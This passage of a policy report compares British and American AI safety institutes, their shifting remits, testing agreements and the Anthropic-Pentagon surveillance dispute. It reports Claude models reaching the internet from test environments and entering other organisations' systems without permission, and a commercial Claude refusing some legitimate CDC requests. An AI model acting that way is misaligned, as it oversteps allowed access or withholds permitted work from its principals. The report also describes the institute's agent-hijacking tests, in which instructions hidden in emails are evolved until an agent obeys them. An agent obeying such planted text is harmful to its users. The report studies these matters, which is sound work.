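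| Weapons and cyberattacks | A main subject of testing | A main subject of guidance and planned testing |
| Loss of control | In the remit, with tests of autonomous systems | Not among Kelly's examples |
| Societal harms | Manipulation, psychological risks and, on paper, bias | Synthetic content and, on paper, individual rights |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |

The two institutes differed most clearly in their tasks. The US institute belonged to a standards agency, so writing guidance was central to its work. It could consult a consortium of 280 companies, universities and other organisations. Kelly hoped that a bank buying an AI system would use the guidance to question the supplier. The UK institute put more of its effort into testing and was further ahead with it. By the end of July, it had already published results, while Kelly was still looking forward to the US institute's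 first tests of unreleased models. The US institute later signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

On societal harms, the UK institute had, if anything, the more detailed list.

### The revocation and what survived it

The programme rested on Executive Order 14110, which a later president could revoke. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with many of Biden's other orders. The opening of the revoking order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), is a general attack on the previous administration, including its diversity policies, and gives no reason specific to AI.

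Trump gave his reasons three days later in another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Federal Register (2025). He wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and made it national policy to strengthen America's dominance in AI. His advisers were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise its rules on how agencies use and buy AI.

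Much of Biden's AI policy survived Trump's order, at least at first. The order left alone any authority that agencies had by law, so it was still illegal for landlords and employers to use software to discriminate. Agencies had also reported meeting the goals Biden set them by the end of 2024, except for a few deadlines that fell in 2025, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected finished documents, such as NIST's guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, to survive unless the new administration had specific objections to them.

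Unfinished rules were more vulnerable. A general freeze on new regulations stopped the BIS reporting rule and a proposal to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models on American computers. Some completed rules were also in doubt. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* left open whether the revocation affected a health department rule on algorithm transparency, which rested partly on Biden's order.

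Protection against everyday harms therefore weakened more than protection against security risks in one important respect, because no presidential order now directed departments to apply the laws against discrimination and fraud to AI. Those laws remained in force, but whether departments applied them to AI would depend on their leaders' priorities.

The US institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it under its own authority. It also had influential support from more than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, which had backed a campaign for Congress to establish it in law. Trump's January orders did not settle its future, and it kept its original name until June 2025, when his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, restructured and renamed it, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026).

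## The US position since 2025: security testing and competitiveness

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. He set it six tasks, which concern security risks, foreign competitors and foreign regulation. None of them concerns individual rights, which his predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had included in the institute's strategic vision a year earlier.

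### The administration's case

Lutnick announced the change in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised to free innovators from them. The institute could not regulate or censor anyone, so his complaint better fits the rest of Biden's programme, especially the proposed rule that would have required AI developers to report to the government every quarter.

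The administration's main argument is about competition. According to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards" and will collect the economic and security rewards. If that is right, a rule that slows American companies is a security risk, because Chinese companies could set those standards instead. Trump made the same point in May 2026, when he cancelled the signing of an order on AI security because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

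The administration therefore wants voluntary standards and wants government testers to concentrate on risks they can demonstrate. It also opposes foreign rules that would burden American firms. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued at the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

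The competitiveness argument is strongest against rules that cost companies a lot and prevent little harm. It is a poor argument against testing, because a hospital or bank may hesitate to buy a model that no independent body has checked. The administration seems to accept this, since it kept the institute and later expanded its testing.

### The six tasks

NIST still lists the tasks that Lutnick set, with "SI" in place of "AI" and few other changes. The institute is to:

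1. write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
2. make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
3. assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
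4. look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker);
5. coordinate evaluations with other agencies, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence services;
6. represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards.

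Set beside the institute's aims in 2024, the list has gained more subjects than it has lost:

| Subject | Aims in 2024 | Tasks since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse | In | In |
| Voluntary guidance for developers | In | In |
| Public safety | In | Not listed |
| Individual rights | In | Not listed |
| Flaws and influence in adversaries' systems | Not listed | In |
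| Adoption of foreign systems, international competition | Not listed | In |
| Opposition to foreign regulation | Not listed | In |

The phrase "demonstrable risks," which Lutnick did not define, narrows the remit less than it seems to. It could mean risks that have already caused harm or risks that testers can show in an experiment. Biased hiring software is demonstrable in both senses, but it falls outside the task because the ability in question must also be one that may threaten national security. Chemical weapons easily meet that condition but are much harder to demonstrate, because testers cannot ethically let a volunteer finish a weapon and have to rely on partial or substitute tasks.

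The tasks do not include the term "loss of control." The nearest wording is "covert, malicious behavior" in the fourth task, but that task concerns adversaries' systems. If an American model deceived its operators, the institute could study the deception under the second task, provided officials considered it a national security risk.

The sixth task is odd for a laboratory because a body that measures how secure AI systems are must now also argue for its own country's products and against other countries' rules. When the institute tells foreign governments that a Chinese model is unsafe, they may reasonably wonder whether it is reporting a measurement or promoting American products.

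### What the AI Action Plan added

Trump published a fuller programme, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies, and more than 25 of them name NIST, as NIST (2026) noted in a presentation of its AI work that March. Several of these actions restate or extend the institute's security work:

- build and update evaluations of AI systems for national security;
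- assess frontier models from China for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points;
- publish guidelines that help federal agencies to run their own evaluations;
- help write technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

Other actions promote the use of AI. The plan calls for NIST to bring together companies, universities and public bodies in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture, to speed up national standards and to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. By March 2026 NIST was organising discussions with the White House science office on barriers to using AI in health care, financial services and education. The institute was to use the results to plan evaluations that would lower those barriers.

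The change of purpose is easiest to see in health care. Biden had asked the health department to set up a way of recording clinical errors caused by AI. Under Trump's plan, the institute is studying why hospitals don't use more AI. Fear of errors is presumably one reason, so an evaluation that showed how often a diagnostic model fails would serve both purposes. But an institute trying to remove barriers to adoption will probably choose different projects from one looking for errors.

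Under the plan, NIST is also to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. NIST is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. Companies may still check their products for misinformation after the change, but NIST will no longer suggest it in the framework.

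NIST still does some work on deepfakes, in a laboratory separate from the institute. The work is meant to give forensic examiners a tested way to judge whether a recording is genuine, with tools reliable enough for court.

### Agreements with developers

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluations before and after a model's release, and research on AI security, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it had since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

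According to NIST's March presentation, such an agreement gives the institute privileged access to models. The institute shares its results confidentially with the developer, which can use them to improve its safeguards. The developer also waives its terms of service so that testers may attack the model and try to get round its safeguards. Separate research agreements give the institute access to private tests held by outside groups, including the evaluator METR, the think tank RAND and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

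The published names and descriptions of the 2026 agreements all concern security. Chris Fall, the institute's new director, said that rigorous measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI "and its national security implications". The testing takes place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). This goes further than Lutnick's second task, which mentions only unclassified evaluations. His fifth task could cover it, since it has the institute work with the intelligence services.

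In June 2026 Trump gave a central part of cyber testing to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic had alarmed intelligence officials and the cybersecurity industry with Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software, according to the news site NOTUS. Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He told officials to create a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

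Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* described the order as a major shift from a more laissez-faire approach. The scheme is still voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out any mandatory licence for new models. NIST has only a consultative role in designing the scheme, and the order does not connect it to the institute's own agreements. The order also defines the models it covers by their cyber abilities alone, so a model that is very good at manipulating lonely people could still fall below the NSA's threshold.

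### A Chinese model under test

The clearest example of the new remit in use is the institute's evaluation of several leading models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. According to NIST's summary, the institute found that the models "advance CCP narratives", meaning those of the Chinese Communist Party. Raimondo's strategic vision included nothing like this evaluation, which follows from Lutnick's third and fourth tasks and from the Action Plan's request to check Chinese models for party talking points.

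Such work is sensible because anybody can download an open-weight model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the institute evaluated in April 2026, and build a product on it. An American company that does so takes on any flaws and political slant the model has, and its customers may never learn where the model came from.

The institute also compares how easily attackers can hijack American and Chinese agents. In a hijacking, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. To test for this, the institute built a copy of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then built an evolutionary search program, which makes many variations of an attack, keeps the ones that work best and varies those again. The institute measures a model's security by how much searching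 the program has to do before an attack succeeds.

This method improves on a fixed list of attacks because a real attacker who fails will try something else. NIST reported that it found strong attacks against leading models in general and that Chinese models were more vulnerable. The institute has published some of its hijacking test code, so other researchers can check at least part of the work. This partly guards against the suspicion that a body with a duty to promote American technology will be hard on Chinese products.

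Since then, the institute has assessed GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and GLM-5.3, released in August, both from another Chinese company, Z.ai, according to NIST's list of the institute's news. The public record probably makes the institute look more preoccupied with China than it is, because it can download an open-weight Chinese model and publish its findings, but it gives American developers many of their results in confidence.

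The Action Plan calls for testing only Chinese models for party narratives, although the same method would work equally well for measuring political slant in American ones. Trump dealt with American models through a July 2025 order to stop the federal government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). American policy therefore still covers bias, but mainly in the political opinions a model expresses. Neither measure directly addresses whether a model treats a black job applicant worse than a white one.

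### The House bill

The institute exists at the discretion of the commerce secretary, and a future secretary could close it. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft bill dated 16 June, would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The scope clause instructs the centre to measure risks from AI systems, "including national security risks and economic security risks". The word "including" allows for other risks, and the director could assess any AI system that he or she considered relevant. But the detailed duties all concern security, such as testing for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and protecting models from theft and tampering. Discrimination, mental health and fraud are not listed. The director could legally study them, but could expect Congress to challenge the decision.

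In some ways the bill is broader than Lutnick's list. It would add nuclear and radiological threats by name and permit classified evaluations. It does not limit the centre to demonstrable risks, and the annual report would have to cover dangerous abilities that AI systems might plausibly gain in the coming years. The bill drops the duty to oppose foreign regulation and would let the centre exchange information and staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that US law treats as adversaries.

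The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. No federal, state or local government could use information a company gave the centre to regulate that company's related activities. This promise makes companies more willing to cooperate on weapons tests, but it would be a serious obstacle if the centre ever studied everyday harms. For example, if a developer shared data showing that its model marked women down in hiring, the regulator with the power to act could not use that data against the developer.

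Congress does not appear to have passed the draft bill by early December 2026. The draft has blanks for the bill number and sponsor, and its table-of-contents entry uses the centre's old name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The bill would require the commerce secretary to set up the renamed centre within 60 days of enactment, and it would expire after five years. NIST's website still describes the existing body and the tasks Lutnick gave it.

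### "Super intelligence" and the September pact

Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, has affected the wording of the institute's documents more than its work. Trump thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had polled his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, Stanciuc reported. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. Kratsios had until 28 November to propose a new legal definition.

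The new term may complicate the work of a body that writes standards. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* warns that federal language may diverge from that of international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. The institute is supposed to help American standards prevail abroad, and it now has to do so using terms that other countries do not use.

On the same day Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI (represented by its president, Greg Brockman) and xAI. They agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out:

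- internal controls that monitor models during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Under the first layer, companies are to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Lutnick gave the institute the same three examples in 2025. The companies must also make sure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is a form of loss of control.

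That last promise was a response to incidents at AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. The institute's list of examples in June 2025 didn't include loss of control, perhaps because it then seemed too speculative to count as demonstrable, but fifteen months later the companies had accidentally demonstrated it.

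The pact does not list discrimination, fraud, privacy or users' mental health among the areas to monitor, though its phrase "areas like" would let a company add them. Biden's officials had described their own voluntary agreements in broader terms. In 2023 they obtained commitments from fifteen AI companies in two rounds, which the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented as part of an effort to protect Americans' "rights and safety".

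Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it carries no penalty for breaking it. The companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). None of the four layers gives the US institute a role, although it already has testing agreements with four of the six signatories. A company could ask the institute to be its outside evaluator, but it could also hire a more lenient one.

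The signatories and officials disagreed about how much they had achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the pact "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

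### How much of the work changed

Lutnick changed the institute's description more than its work on everyday harms, because it had done very little work on rights. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, had already concentrated on security in 2024. NIST's list of the institute's work under its original name includes research on agents, draft guidelines, a joint test with the UK institute and an international meeting, and nothing on the list is about discrimination.

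Much of the security work also continued. The institute published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025, five months before the renaming, and was still developing them in 2026. It worked with the UK institute again in 2026 and still leads an interagency taskforce on AI and national security. Its draft guidance on measuring uplift, published that November, follows on from Kelly's 2024 guidance on misuse.

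The additions made more difference than the deletions. Assessing Chinese models, tracking competition with China, and trying to get American hospitals, banks and factories to use AI are all substantial new lines of work. The organisation is small, so work such as testing GLM-5.3 for backdoors leaves its staff less time to test American models.

Removing individual rights from the remit could still limit what the body tests later. In 2024, a director could have cited the strategic vision as grounds for testing frontier models for biased outputs before release. To run the same tests today, a director would first have to persuade the commerce secretary that harms such as unfair hiring threaten national security.

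## The case for covering discrimination, surveillance and other everyday harms

By the summer of 2025 neither institute listed discrimination among its subjects, and neither lists government surveillance now. Critics in both countries think this is a mistake. The Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the groups whose work on societal harms the UK institute was supposed to build on, makes the fullest argument. Its May 2024 essay *Safety first?* defines AI safety as protecting people and society from the whole range of harms that AI systems cause, from a single failure to society-wide damage.

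### The argument for breadth

The critics argue that everyday harms are already happening and depend on how people use a system as well as on the model inside it. They also argue that states tend not to regulate what they do not measure.

Evidence of these harms is easy to find. When Peter Kyle took bias out of the UK institute's remit in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. He warned that the public might turn against AI if governments ignored such risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The Dutch case was presumably the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, using software that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign.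 The Australian case was probably Robodebt, in which the government demanded money from welfare claimants, many of whom owed nothing, after a computer estimated their fortnightly income by averaging their yearly income.

These cases are weak evidence for changing the institute's list of harms, because neither involved anything like frontier AI. Robodebt relied on simple averaging. A body that tests the most advanced models would have missed both scandals even with bias in its remit. To address such harms, the institute would also have to look at different systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute did ask for the remit to cover risks from systems that are "not necessarily 'frontier'", along with the people and decisions behind them.

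Its main argument is that the harm an AI system does depends on how it is used. Engineers who test an aeroplane engine know roughly how airlines will run it, but nobody knows that about a general-purpose model, which may end up in thousands of products. A developer who makes a small change to one of those products can alter its behaviour unpredictably or accidentally remove a safety feature. The harm also depends on the people around the system. A caseworker with time to question a doubtful recommendation will do less damage than one rushing through forty files. The UK government accepted some of this in 2023, when it wrote that governments needed "technical and sociotechnical expertise", meaning knowledge of both the machine and the people and organisations around it.

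The essay drew on interviews with dozens of people who work on evaluations, conducted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024). It concluded that companies can game existing tests by training a model on the test questions or by choosing tests on which it scores well. It also found the tests "particularly poorly suited" to measuring effects on minority communities. One reason may be that scores average over all users. A model that fails 30% of the time for 1% of its users and never fails for anyone else would still score 99.7%.

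But if discrimination depends so heavily on how a model is used, laboratory tests before release will miss much of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that the UK institute work with sector regulators and test products in the settings where people use them. This is closer to the government's position than the 2025 dispute suggests. Both sides want specialists in fields such as housing and medicine to handle problems in those fields, but they disagree about whether the state's best AI testers should help.

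On measurement, the essay observed that in other sectors well-funded public bodies produce the information that regulators and campaigners act on. Without such a body, most of the evidence on AI comes from companies, which have commercial reasons to test for performance and for failures that would embarrass them. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, had a similar worry about training data. He said that a government that stopped looking at it would leave "critical decisions to the most powerful internet platforms", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*.

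Parliament banned discrimination at work decades before anybody could measure bias in a language model, so this argument is too strong as a general rule. It is more convincing as a point about enforcement. If a model marks down a woman's job application, she sees one rejection and cannot tell why. Somebody who sends the same model thousands of matched applications can see the pattern, and a regulator can then act on it.

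Critics of the US institute's renaming have relied more on public opinion. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, analysed 10,068 public comments submitted to the White House for its AI Action Plan. Close to 94% of the civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer restrictions. These figures support a broad remit less strongly than they appear to, because people who write to the White House about AI are not a representative sample of the public, and "safety" could mean fair hiring to one respondent and bioweapons to another.

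### Do other bodies have it covered?

The British government's main reply is that others are responsible for tackling bias. A spokesperson for the technology department told UKTN that it would tackle bias by "supporting market innovation and regulators". Biden's officials had similarly divided the work, giving civil rights duties to departments across the US government.

The reply is right about the law. A British employer who discriminates breaks the Equality Act whatever software they used, and an equality regulator or a tribunal can act on it, which the institute can't. But the regulators may not be equipped to do so. An earlier Ada Lovelace Institute report raised serious questions about gaps in what they cover and about their resources, according to GRIP's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation*. The government also seemed to have no plan ready. Meyer (2025)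 asked it who would now monitor bias in AI and had received no answer when *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* came out.

As in the US, the reply is also weaker when the flaw is in the model itself and so affects every customer. An equality regulator could in principle send its questions to the institute and use the answers. Kyle's exclusion makes that harder, because the institute would have to justify work that a minister has told it not to focus on.

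### Would a broader body lose focus?

A small expert body can't study everything, and its critics' requests quickly add up. Carvão and his colleagues wanted national security, public safety and innovation to be "co-equal partners" in the US institute's work, but that would not help a director with one vacancy decide whom to hire. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) also criticised the UK institute as too narrow, but it objected to the institute studying risks at all when it could have been teaching the world how to use AI. If ministers had met all these requests, the institute would have had little time left to study dangers such as nerve agents.

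The argument for focus does not show that the UK institute had to drop bias, since it still covers emotional attachment to chatbots and the labour market. A modest amount of work on bias would also take few resources. The criminal misuse team's method, which uses reworded requests and automatic grading, could be used to test whether a model's advice changes with the name on a CV. The institute had also invited outside researchers to apply for grants on societal harms, as Meyer noted, which gave it a way to cover bias without using much of its own staff's time.

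Focus is therefore a good reason to keep work on bias small. It does not explain why a minister should rule the work out.

*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the British body the only well-resourced institute of its kind. If that is right, other institutes may not give comparable attention to a subject that the UK institute drops.

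### Does work on bias invite party politics?

Kyle's other reason for the exclusion was that scientists should not decide what counts as bias. The American experience gives him some support. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, asked for the US institute's documents containing terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias", but not for documents about pathogens (ADF, 2025). The request covered the period from January 2023 to the day Trump returned to office.

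The new administration's campaign against "ideological bias" drew the US institute into politics even though the institute had done hardly any work on bias. That same month, NIST told scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and even "AI safety" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the directive was raising questions about how party priorities might shape the study of AI at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

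The reply is strongest on freedom of speech, because people would be right to distrust a government laboratory that graded models on which opinions they should express. The reply is weaker on hiring or lending, where the law already forbids certain differences in treatment. A minister who removes bias from the list is also making a political choice.

### When the government is the one watching

Surveillance is harder than discrimination for either institute to take on, because the most worrying user is often the state. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation "in the heart of the UK government". That position helps it get a minister's attention, but would be a handicap if it had to report that a police force was using AI unlawfully. Its criminal misuse team works jointly with the Home Office, and Kyle named the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the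 national security community among the institute's partners. The US institute has similar ties to the defence department and the intelligence services.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that the UK institute study tools the government was piloting, such as AI Red Box, which summarises documents for civil servants. But this is one of the easier government uses of AI to examine, since ministers have little reason to keep its faults secret.

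A cursory examination might be worse than none. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would give military AI systems official approval before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry. Evaluators of surveillance would need the same independence from the government.

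In Britain, regulators and judges deal with discrimination and surveillance, rather than the AI institute. The data protection regulator can investigate how police forces handle personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can act when public bodies discriminate. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees phone tapping and other covert methods. All three have statutory powers, so a minister cannot abolish their duties by renaming a body.

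In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court could hold the police to that duty, but someone else had to test the software. Police forces later commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which reported in 2023. It found no significant difference between ethnic groups at a strict matching setting, but at looser settings the software wrongly flagged black people more often. This shows that a public laboratory other than the AI institute can usefully test a surveillance tool. The result also supports the critics' point about use, because the software's fairness depended on a setting that the police chose.

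American protection is more scattered. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and in 2018 the Supreme Court applied it to phone companies' records of where a customer had been. Agencies can sometimes avoid the warrant requirement by buying similar data from brokers. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies do with their records about people. The White House budget office sets rules for the government's own use of AI, but they do not apply to national security systems. Trump's officials rewrote those rules in April 2025. Neither country has copied the European Union's bans on certain uses of AI.

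### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

With national security systems outside those rules, one limit written specifically for AI came from a supplier, Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. It also records that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon came to permit the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limit was only a written promise, as Anthropic could not enforce it through software or directly see how the Pentagon was using the model.

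In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It believed that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A plausible example is an agency that lawfully buys millions of location records. Without AI, its staff could examine only a few of them closely, but an AI system could go through them all.

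Anthropic also had a technical worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A testing institute could investigate this by giving the model a foreign intelligence task, forbidding it to gather data on Americans, and counting how often it did so anyway. The US institute has a testing agreement with Anthropic and works with the Pentagon, but none of its six tasks mentions privacy.

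On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

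The Pentagon had a reasonable point about who should decide, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, argued that a vital supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude. But it is a poor reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

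Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she added that the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions is not a supply chain risk under that law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

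The majority's fear is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are running in national security systems. But the fear has some basis, because a model can refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

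Both rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its demands, so neither settled whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or what "mass surveillance" covers. Other groups saw that the dispute affected more than one company. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked to support Anthropic in court (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). After the appeals ruling, the technology trade association CCIA warned of greater uncertainty for government contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

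On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

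Even a win for Anthropic would protect Americans only from surveillance that uses Claude, and would not protect foreigners. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract to buy AI services. If a supplier agrees to that clause, only existing law limits the department's use of its AI for surveillance, and Anthropic considers that law out of date.

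## How other governments drew the line

British and American ministers chose to focus their institutes on security, though the technology did not require it. Other governments set up AI safety bodies at about the same time, and several included subjects that Peter Kyle or Howard Lutnick left out, such as bias and fraud. Only the European Union also gave its body the power to punish companies.

| Body | Host | Harms named | Tasks | Powers over companies | Stated reason |
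|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (2024) | European Commission | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, threats to fundamental rights | Testing, guidance, enforcement, promotion of AI | Yes | Protect health, safety and rights while encouraging AI |
| Japan (2024) | IT Promotion Agency, with several ministries | Flexible; its guide includes fairness, privacy and misinformation | Surveys, evaluation methods, standards | None | Balance innovation with risk management |
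| South Korea (2024) | State electronics research institute | "Various risks" of using AI | Research, evaluation, policy | None | Reduce risks that hold Korean companies back abroad |
| Canada (2024) | Innovation ministry | Fraud, disinformation, election interference, cyber breaches, systems that hinder human oversight | Research and research funding | None | Public trust |
| India (2025) | Electronics and IT ministry | Deepfakes, bias | Commissioning tools from universities and companies | None announced | Reliable, secure and inclusive AI |
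| Australia (announced 2025) | Industry department | "Risks and harms", with no list | Testing, help for regulators, advice on laws | None announced | Keep people safe and build confidence in AI |

### The EU AI Office and systemic risk

The European Commission, the EU's executive, founded its AI Office on 24 January 2024, according to an OECD database entry, *EU AI Office* (2026). The office enforces part of the AI Act, a single law that covers bioweapons, hiring software and police cameras. It is mainly responsible for general-purpose models, and its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk".

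The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that arises from the abilities of the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. This definition is broad enough to include almost every harm the British and American institutes have argued over.

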